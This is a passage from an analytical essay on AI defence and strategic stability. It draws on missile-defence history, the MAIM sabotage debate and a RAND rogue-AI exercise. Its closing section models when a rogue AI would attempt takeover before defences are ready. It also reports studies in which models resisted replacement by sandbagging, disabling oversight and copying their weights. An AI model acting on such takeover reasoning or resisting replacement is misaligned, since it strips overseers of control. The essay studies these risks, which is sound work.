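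Some participants give SDI more credit. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War. SDI did dominate the Reykjavik summit, so some role is hard to rule out. But Podvig found that Soviet positions on the main issues did not change between 1983 and the return to negotiations, so fear of SDI is unlikely to have forced that return. However, he relies heavily on one official's papers, which are better evidence of what the government ordered than of what Gorbachev feared.

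### Forty-four interceptors and North Korea

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty, and it left the following June. He wanted defences against countries with a few missiles, above all North Korea. The Clinton administration had already planned a two-site system for this purpose, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated its cost in January 2002. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska and California in 2004, and there were 44 by the end of 2017. Sankaran puts spending on this system since 2001 at more than $67 billion.

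Russia's first response was to declare, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. The causal link is unusually clear because the Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on the written condition that the United States stayed in the 1972 treaty.

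The wider arms race that critics had predicted did not follow, at least for many years. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and both countries continued to shrink their arsenals. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Cimbala and Lowther, *Strategic Missile Defense and Nuclear Arms Control*, 2024). Even if 44 interceptors had each hit a different warhead, they would have stopped less than 3 percent of an attack with 1,550 warheads.

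Russian leaders still objected. In 2011, President Dmitry Medvedev warned that "a new arms race will begin" without an agreement on American defences, including interceptors planned for Romania and Poland. In 2018, Putin presented several new weapons, among them the Avangard glide vehicle, as a response to the American withdrawal. A glide vehicle separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, which makes it hard to track and intercept.

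Avangard's history complicates his claim. Soviet designers proposed a glide vehicle called Albatros in 1987 to defeat SDI, and tested it twice in 1990. Podvig reports that Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as a response to the new American defences. The United States did not put its first interceptor in a silo until that July. Russia was therefore using the interceptors to justify a 17-year-old project. But the project did start as an answer to an American missile defence, though one that was never built.

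China had more reason to worry about 44 interceptors. In the early 2000s, it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. According to a 2022 Pentagon report quoted by Sankaran, Chinese leaders feared an American breakthrough "that negates Beijing's ballistic missile arsenal". In 2021, China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit, so it could approach the United States from the south and avoid radars that face north.

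China's arsenal has also grown rapidly. The Pentagon estimated it at just over 200 warheads in 2020, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600. Missile defence is a plausible cause but probably not the only one. China had also become richer, faced a more hostile United States and had reason to prepare for a nuclear crisis over Taiwan. The timing does not fit missile defence especially well, since the fastest growth came about 20 years after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, when the number of interceptors in Alaska and California was no longer rising. Until Chinese archives open, nobody can say how much of the growth would have happened without missile defence.

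### How a thin defence gets thicker

American governments repeatedly promised that these defences were not meant for Russia or China. Sankaran thinks the promises did not match the technology. He describes a "technology creep" in which engineers, project managers and armed services keep making improvements that each look small, and senior officials rarely ask how the result will look to a rival.

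In 2009, for example, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled a $700 million effort to put several small weapons on each interceptor, so that one interceptor could destroy several warheads. He said it was "designed to deal with a more complex threat" from China or Russia and was unnecessary against Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon revived the project in 2015 and now expects to use the technology in its next interceptor.

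Better tactics can have a similar effect. In 2021, the United States tested an interceptor that would let crews fire once, see whether they had hit, and fire again only if they had missed. Suppose each shot has a 50 percent chance of success. Firing two interceptors at every missile gives a 75 percent chance of destroying it, and 44 interceptors are enough for 22 missiles. Firing the second only if the first misses gives the same chance but uses an average of 1.5 interceptors per missile, so the same 44 are enough for about 29 missiles, roughly a third more.

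Regional defences have expanded gradually in the same way. In the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators agreed on limits to distinguish regional interceptors from those that could protect a whole country. Regional interceptors would fly no faster than three kilometres a second, and neither country would test them against missiles with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The American SM-3 interceptor, which the United States placed in Romania and Poland, exceeded the agreed speed. Congress then ordered a test of a newer version against an intercontinental missile, which succeeded in 2020. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official quoted by Sankaran, said American officials had earlier "ridiculed Russian expressions of concern" about the SM-3.

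These interceptors would threaten Russian missiles more from ships near the American coast than from Romania and Poland, and the United States could soon have as many as 50 ships able to carry them. Russian planners have reason for alarm if they assume that the improvements will continue, even if they don't suspect a secret American plot.

### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he put the cost at $175 billion and expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029.

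The higher figure in that headline comes from CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), which estimates the cost of building such a system and running it for 20 years. The Pentagon has not said how many interceptors it will buy, so CBO designed its own version from the president's order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, rejects the estimate and says the system will stay within $185 billion. Both figures could be right if he is planning a much smaller system.

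Even CBO's version could not stop a full Russian attack. David Mosher, CBO's director of national security analysis, said it was sized for a large North Korean attack or "a modest attack from Russia or China", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. Its 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Interceptors in low orbits circle the Earth constantly, so at any moment most are too far from a launch site to reach a missile while its engines are burning.

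These numbers look poor by Nitze's test of cost-effectiveness. The space interceptors make up about 60 percent of the cost, roughly $720 billion, or $72 billion for each missile they could engage at once. Even if an extra missile and its silo cost a rival $1 billion, the defence would cost about 70 times as much. Other layers might stop missiles that got past the satellites, and cheaper launches could improve the ratio, but it would have to improve enormously for the defence to pass the test.

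The satellites may also fail Nitze's test of survivability. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* asks how the United States would protect the interceptors from attack in space. Soviet designers found the same weakness in SDI 40 years ago.

*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a still higher estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation. Congress has been more cautious than the president. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the programme received $24.4 billion last year and that the administration has requested $17.5 billion this year. At a hearing in September, Senator Angus King concluded from the estimates that protecting the whole country was "not in the cards".

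Russia and China objected to the US Golden Dome plan well before much of it existed. In May 2025, they called it "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of seeking the ability to carry out a first strike, according to Liang's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (2025). A year later, they called it "a clear threat to strategic stability", as Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*. The 2026 statement also criticised Washington for failing to work on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*.

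New START expired in February 2026, which left the United States and Russia with no treaty limits on their nuclear arsenals. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In September, the Kremlin said talks on a new treaty should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

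The sequence of events does not support blaming Golden Dome for the treaty's end. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine and two years before Trump's order. After Golden Dome was announced, Russia offered to keep the treaty's main limits for the time being. Washington turned the offer down because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, and a large American shield would give it even less.

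So far, Golden Dome has produced diplomatic protests and another obstacle to arms control. No one has yet shown that it caused Russia or China to build a particular weapon. That is only weak evidence that the shield is safe, because it is still mostly a plan and a new missile can take a decade to develop. If Russia and China do deploy more missiles in the 2030s, they will probably cite Golden Dome, and it will again be hard to tell which missiles they would have built anyway.

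### Defences aimed at someone else

Sentinel and the interceptors for North Korea are the closest precedents for a defence against rogue AI, because in both cases the United States said it was worried about a country other than its main rival. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense* reasonably argues that even limited protection removes an enemy's option of a "cheap shot". Forty-four interceptors might save an American city from North Korea, but they could do very little against Russia.

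Larger rivals had good reasons to doubt that American defences would stay limited, although Russian and Chinese officials often exaggerated what the existing interceptors could do. Sentinel's purpose changed within 18 months. The policy of defending only against small arsenals lasted much longer, but Trump's order ended it, and much of the technology developed under that policy is now available for a larger shield.

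The size of a rival's own forces mattered as well. Russia had warheads to spare, so although it complained about the thin defence, it kept cutting its arsenal for years. Countries with small arsenals had fewer to spare, and Britain reacted strongly to just 64 interceptors around Moscow. A government that expects to have far less AI capability than its rival might likewise feel threatened by a defensive system that a stronger government would ignore.

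Russia and China didn't expect North Korea to attack them, so an American shield against North Korean missiles offered them almost nothing. But a rogue AI that spread across the internet could damage Russian and Chinese networks as easily as American ones, so their governments would have a reason to want it stopped.

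## Would rival states treat an AI defender as a threat?

A government that feared a runaway AI would have some reason to welcome a foreign program that could stop it, but would also want to know what else the program could do. Rivals have little to fear from a better software patch, but they would have good reason to fear a program that breaks into their computers, even to stop an AI they also want stopped. A defence that never leaves its owner's network can also alarm them if it blocks something they rely on for their own safety.

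### Jervis's test

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort in a mountain pass is only useful for defence, while a tank division can defend a border or cross it. If states can see the difference, a country that only wants to be safe can build forts without frightening its neighbours, and a country that buys tanks gives them early warning of a possible attack. Jervis thought the most dangerous world was one where attack has the advantage and states can't tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

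Hardened software resembles the fort. Installing the latest PHP patch on a web server doesn't make it better at attacking other computers. A model that watches a hospital's own network for intruders also passes the test if it can act only on that network. So does a checker such as Scientist AI, if it only blocks its owner's agents.

Rival states would have reason to treat hunter/killer AI as a threat, because it could also attack their own AI systems. Suppose a rogue AI is running on a server in Shanghai and an American agency sends a hunter after it without asking China. The hunter could sabotage a Chinese company's AI by the same steps, and the agency could redirect it with a short instruction. Even if the hunter were restricted to American networks, Chinese officials would have to trust the agency not to lift the restriction.

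The test is harder to apply to an AI that finds flaws for people to fix. For example, an intelligence agency would have highly valued Anthropic's list of undisclosed flaws. A rival could install every patch and still worry about who knew of the flaws before it did.

Inspections might not settle such worries. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology needs special facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often the same technology. To tell military uses from civilian ones, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

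Even a defensive AI that passes Jervis's test may threaten rival states. Missile interceptors around a city can't invade anyone, but they can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. Similarly, if states came to depend on being able to sabotage one another's AI projects, a purely defensive AI could threaten rivals by blocking that sabotage.

### Peace through sabotage

Three Americans predicted in March 2025 that governments would depend on exactly that: Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

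The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. If one state built it and kept control, that state might gain a decisive strategic advantage over the others. If it lost control, the others would still be in danger. They would therefore threaten to disable the project before it was finished. They could secretly corrupt the model's training, attack a data centre through its software or, in the extreme case, bomb it. If every state expects this, none should dare to bid for dominance.

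Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is believable because AI projects are easy to damage. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The proposal draws on the history of missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja count advanced anti-missile technology among the "superweapons" a superintelligence might invent, because a state that could stop nuclear missiles would no longer have to fear retaliation. They also advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rested on similar reasoning, since each superpower reassured the other by leaving most of its territory undefended.

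An AI defender that guards a data centre would upset this arrangement, because the defences that keep out a rogue AI would largely keep out foreign saboteurs too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 50 percent chance that a rival's project will bring the rival dominance in a few years. If the government rates the harm of that outcome at 100, doing nothing has an expected harm of 50. Sabotage would cut the chance to 10 percent, for an expected harm of 10, but the risk of war would add 20. The total would be 30, so sabotage looks better. The government might still wait a year in the hope of a deal, because it could carry out the sabotage later.

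Now suppose the rival announces an AI defender that will protect the project from next year. Once the defender is working, sabotage would cut the chance of dominance only to 45 percent, for a total loss of 65, so the government would no longer attempt it. But because the government could no longer put off sabotage until later, it would have more reason to attack while the defender is being installed.

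Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, sees more benefit in such protection. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he lists hardening, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, because attackers are less likely to try if they expect to fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

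Both sides of this argument draw on the Cold War, but they compare an AI project to different things. Under MAIM, the project is like a first-strike weapon under construction, so protecting it threatens rivals. The case for resilience is stronger if the project is like a missile silo, which makes everyone safer when an enemy can't easily destroy it. The silo comparison fits a data centre that runs an economy's ordinary software. It fits less well if the data centre also houses the project that a rival fears most, and a defender would often be protecting both.

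### What the critics of MAIM say

For MAIM to work, a government would have to know when a rival's project had become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is much harder than MAIM assumes. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leaves little physical evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built on a comparatively small budget. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it happened too quickly, or because it happened in one of many laboratories spread across several sites.

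Mistakes in either direction could do great harm. If American officials thought chips meant for a national cloud service were part of a bid for superintelligence, they might sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If they missed a real bid, they might never get another chance to stop it. Spying would create suspicion too, because a spy who can see a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

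AI defenders would make this problem worse. A system that is good at finding intruders would also find foreign spies, including those whose reports might have reassured their governments. A rival that lost its sources just as a secret project was growing would probably assume the project was a threat.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, focuses on red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks had suggested drawing one at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, and that a company could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Improving a model's general programming ability can also unintentionally make it better at AI research, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model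 will be able to do.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and even the successful Stuxnet attack probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the essay's author had not seen an exercise in which this halted AI development. To deter a rival, a state might have to threaten attacks on things other than AI. Hardening a power grid against rogue AI would then weaken that threat too, so states could object to even the most innocent kind of defence.

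In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM could match the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. They also question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the American and Chinese AI industries are probably only months apart.

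### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The saboteur acts before the dangerous system exists, so the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody learns who carried it out. They also argued that many of the objections are about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack one another with or without MAIM. They said that talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation would at least make those attacks less likely.

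They don't think red lines have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They also expect the shift from fully automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. If a rival pressed on, it would have to divert money from research to protection.

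This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM fails because it isn't a copy of nuclear deterrence, but the difference makes MAIM less stable. A country with submarines at sea can wait to see whether a warning is real, because it can retaliate after an attack, whereas a country relying on sabotage has to act before the rival's project succeeds, while the evidence is still uncertain. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weak, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but few outsiders would notice a company handing a little more of its research to AI each month.

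The reply is more persuasive about the race itself. Governments could consider sabotage even if nobody had named it, and the critics don't show that governments would refrain. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state which hardens its project while refusing inspections and negotiations would confirm its "belligerent intentions". This is awkward for AI defenders, because a company might harden a data centre and keep the details secret simply because one of its models had escaped, and from abroad the two cases could look much the same.

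### Would losing the AI race mean losing everything?

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be worse off if it waits. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether AI could tempt states to fight to secure a lead or to deny one to a rival. Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant route from an AI race to war, but he points out that tempted leaders would still have to decide that the likely gains outweighed the risks. Chinese leaders might prefer to wait for American companies to make the expensive discoveries, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, they would have little reason to bomb the laboratories they were learning from.

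The temptation to sabotage a rival depends heavily on how likely the rival is to gain a decisive advantage. In the earlier example, sabotage looked worthwhile because the government thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of dominance. If it had put the chance at 10 percent, its expected loss would have been 10 from doing nothing and at least 20 from sabotage.

James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to give any country dominance over a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. Such a rival can destroy cities without first winning a war. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To escape this danger, a country would need AI that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or stop almost all of them afterward.

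Destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers, and hitting them all at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent planner could calculate a trustworthy probability of success. The enemy could add decoys or use private coin flips to decide where to move its forces. An AI that broke into the enemy's command system might disable it for a while, but something else would have to destroy the weapons. The enemy could also disconnect more of that system from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

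He is even more doubtful about a perfect defence. An enemy could use missiles that change course, underwater drones or bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon gives better reasons for his view than they do for theirs, though he concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control the minds of enemy leaders. His argument is also less reassuring in a crisis, because AI could improve the odds of a first strike without making it reliable. Fearon accepts that this could lead to an arms race or make each side more afraid that the other was about to attack. Mueller adds that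 leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

Fearon also argues that each side today has to worry that the other has secretly entered its military networks, so neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work. He thinks this doubt could slightly discourage war. But if one side could remove every intruder from its own networks and also disable the other's communications, it might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a time. A powerful AI defender could do both, using a monitor to clear out intruders and a hunter to disable communications.

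A hunter could make nuclear forces more dangerous without ever touching them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries are less likely to use AI recklessly in their nuclear forces if they are confident that those forces would survive an attack. A government that feared that a hunter could cut off its commanders' communications might automate more of its nuclear response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar reason. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would give local commanders the authority to launch.

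### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to test how American officials might react to a rogue AI. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with different groups, 50 people in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly policy analysts. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

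Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading across the world's computers and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

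The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

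The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking Chinese engineers to help isolate infected networks. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them lean towards stronger action. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any such crisis. Members of one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications by then.

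Four runs of one invented scenario can't show how likely a war would be. Nobody played the Chinese government, and RAND told the players after a week who was responsible. In the real Medicare breach, the Australian government found out only because OpenAI told it. Working out who was responsible might take even longer if an AI had no owner willing to report it or had planted false clues.

### How a defence could start a war

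Suppose a rogue AI attacked both the United States and China, and American officials wrongly blamed China and sent forces towards Taiwan. Chinese officials, whose own power stations were failing, might then conclude that the United States had caused the failures and was preparing to invade. Each government would take the other's reaction as proof of guilt, and the AI would keep spreading while the two countries best able to stop it prepared to fight each other.

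A hunter could cause the same confusion even if American officials knew what they were chasing. If it followed a rogue AI built by an American company into the servers of a Chinese telephone network, Chinese investigators would find two foreign programs breaking into machines and might not be able to tell which one the American government controlled. If the hunter shut down a server that carried military messages, a Chinese commander's safest assumption would be that an attack had begun. A phone call beforehand would help, but the hunter would already be at work while Chinese officials decided whether to believe it.

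More drastic measures would be even harder for rival states to see as harmless. Players in RAND's exercise suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer warned other countries could mistake for a nuclear first strike. Disconnecting a country from the internet is much milder, but a government might also do that just before launching a cyberattack, to protect its own networks from retaliation.

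Mueller offers some reassurance, because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. Leaders have to choose them, and in a false alarm somebody can still decide to wait. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to make that judgement. The risk would grow if defenders on both sides acted faster than people could follow, because nobody might have the chance to question an alarm as Petrov did.

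Secrecy would also make misjudgements more likely. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither rival can tell how far the other has got, and that faster, more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. An AI defender developed in secret, as Bengio proposed in 2023, could cause both problems if a rival heard about it and rushed to build its own.

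### Missile defence and AI defence compared

The Cold War argument carries over to some parts of AI defence much better than to others.

| | Missile defence | AI defence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites can photograph radars and launch sites | A hunter can run in the same data centre as a chatbot |
| Speed | A nationwide system takes years to build | An operator can copy or redirect a working defender very quickly |
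| Copying | A rival has to build every interceptor | Anyone with the files can reuse a patch or a stolen program |
| Retaliation | Interceptors can stop the warheads that survive a first strike | Most defenders affect sabotage and spying, and leave warheads alone |
| Number of actors | Mainly two superpowers, and a few smaller nuclear powers | Many governments and companies, as well as the rogue AI |

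AI defenders are more alarming to rivals than missile interceptors because they are harder to see and faster. A large radar gave the other side years of warning, but an AI defender might give none. A cautious rival would therefore prepare for the most capable defender it could imagine, as American planners did with Soviet interceptors.

Software is easy to copy, so a patch written in California can protect a hospital in Wuhan the same day, whereas American missile interceptors in Alaska don't protect anyone in China. But easy copying also makes offensive tools dangerous, because others can reuse them. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a method that America's National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. An AI that hunted rogue systems across borders would leave copies of itself, or at least traces of its methods, on the computers of the states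 most worried about it.

The missile-defence argument applies least to retaliation. An AI that patches software or deletes a rogue program can't stop a missile in flight, and if Fearon is right, even a very capable one would leave nuclear deterrence largely intact. The exceptions are an AI that hunts rogue programs and can reach an enemy's command systems, and one that protects a project a rival thinks will bring dominance.

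The number of actors makes agreements harder to reach and enforce. Moscow and Washington could negotiate over launchers they owned, but private companies build most frontier AI. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing it, according to AI Frontiers. The American programme that authorises firms to pursue criminal groups abroad could also lead to private firms operating hunters. If Chinese officials caught one of those hunters in a Chinese network, they would have to work out whether it belonged to a company, a criminal gang or the American government, or had gone rogue.

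## How would a rogue AI respond to a defence?

A rogue AI that can plan ahead may react to a defence while people are still building it. If the AI expected the defence to work, it might give up, or it might attack while it still had a chance. Its choice would depend largely on what it could gain by holding back, which is little if it expects people to delete it anyway.

Much of the research on this question concerns misaligned AI systems that have not gone rogue yet. These systems have goals their developers didn't intend, but they still run on their developers' computers and have to decide whether to rebel.

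### Why threats may fail

During the Cold War, each superpower tried to deter the other by threatening things the other's leaders valued, including their cities and their own lives. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that this would work on a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid them. Sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and find its own computing power.

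Threats are weaker against an AI that has copies of itself. If an AI had 1,000 copies with the same goal, a threat to delete whichever one attacked a power grid would put only one of them at risk. A copy that cared about the goal and not about itself might accept deletion.

Even an AI that wanted to survive might ignore a threat. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that companies own their AI systems and may legally delete them at will. A misaligned AI would therefore expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it however it behaved, so the threat of further penalties would give it almost no extra reason to behave well.

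The agents in the 2026 incidents do not seem to have weighed consequences in this way. Claude Mythos 5 kept going despite strong hints that its targets were real, and it would probably have treated a threat as part of the exercise too.

### What might hold an AI back

A defence can also deter by making failure likely, without threatening punishment. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational AI would try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Strong defences could discourage such an AI even if it valued nothing that people could threaten. They should work better on an AI that expects to keep running if it behaves than on one already being hunted, which may prefer even a tiny chance of success to none.

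Salib and Goldstein think imperfect defences could help. A global off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky for the AI. They also suggest a "dead hand", an emergency system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips. People could manage with ordinary chips, but the AI might lose what it most needed. However, this would not deter an AI that already had enough chips or cared only about finishing its current task, and a false alarm could wreck a huge industry.

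### Attacking before the defence is ready

If an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and will have the same chance next year, it has no reason to hurry. But if its developer then announces a defence that will cut the chance to 1 percent, the AI should try before the defence is ready, if it is going to try at all.

Whether a rogue AI would attempt a takeover depends on how much it values leaving people in charge. Suppose it values taking over at 100, failing at 0 and leaving people in charge at 5. If an attempt has an expected value of 10 now but only 1 once the defence is working, the AI would attack now. Announcing the defence in advance would therefore provoke this AI, even though the finished defence would deter it. If it valued leaving people in charge at 20, it would not attack at either time.

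Developers could reduce the danger by finishing a defence before announcing it. That would be difficult if they used the AI they were defending against to help write it, and a secret project could alarm rival governments.

An AI may face a deadline even if nobody builds a defence. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training could change the AI's goals, or its developers could abandon it for a better model. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Otto and SammyDMartin, says that a model due for replacement within months might need to rebel at the first opportunity, however slim, instead of waiting until it was sure to win. Otto and SammyDMartin add that an AI might act too early because it was overconfident or wanted something much smaller than control of the world.

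There is some evidence that models resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from around the end of 2024, in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models deliberately made subtle mistakes, tried to disable oversight and copied what they believed were their own weights to other servers. However, in one of the studies the models were protecting goals the researchers had given them in their instructions. Resisting replacement is also much less extreme than gambling on a takeover.

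An AI might also stay quiet if it expected its successor to want the same things. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* makes this point about an AI too weak to be confident of winning. If the AI saw a 30 percent chance that a later model would take over and serve its goals, it would do better to wait than to make an attempt that had a 10 percent chance of success and would put people on their guard.

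Some defences give an AI more reason to attack than others. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that earns a reward at every step until people shut it down. It can remove this danger by confronting them, but at a one-time loss of reward. Suppose it earns one unit a month, cares only about the next 100 months and is sure to win a confrontation. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown each month, it can expect about 63 units if it does nothing, so it would sacrifice up to 37 to be safe. With a 5 percent chance, it can expect only about 20 and would sacrifice up to 80.

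Hunter/killer AI could make a rogue AI more likely to be shut down but also make it more difficult for the rogue AI to fight back, so the overall effect on the rogue AI's incentive to attack is unclear. Hardening a power grid makes an attack more difficult without making shutdown more likely for an AI that behaves. In this model, hardening is therefore the safer defence to announce, though an AI might still rush to attack before the work was finished.

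### Would an early failure be better?

Announcing a defence could provoke a rogue AI to attack early, which could be better for people if its chance of success would otherwise grow. Suppose that chance is 10 percent now and would be 60 percent within two years. Provoking an attack now makes people safer if the AI would otherwise have attacked at the end of that period. But if it would never have attacked, the announcement creates a 10 percent chance of disaster.

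*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses models that behave well only until they no longer need to. It says people could probably recover from early rebellions, even some catastrophic ones, but might not recover if many systems rebelled together once people depended on AI to keep track of a complicated world. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that people would have some chance against a moderately powerful AI and, if they won, might decide not to build another. If the AI were far more powerful, they would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

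*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* describes a hypothetical failed plan that kills 100,000 people and, its author hopes, makes the rest of humanity more careful. It also says the warning might never come, because AI could improve so quickly, from a quarter of human ability to three times it, that the first serious attempt succeeds.

People would also have to notice the warning and understand it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for a day and a half. A failed takeover would be harder to overlook, but governments might blame one another for it. Even a warning they understood correctly would not come close to justifying a 10 percent chance of permanent defeat, so nobody should provoke an attempt on purpose.

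### Why not make a deal?

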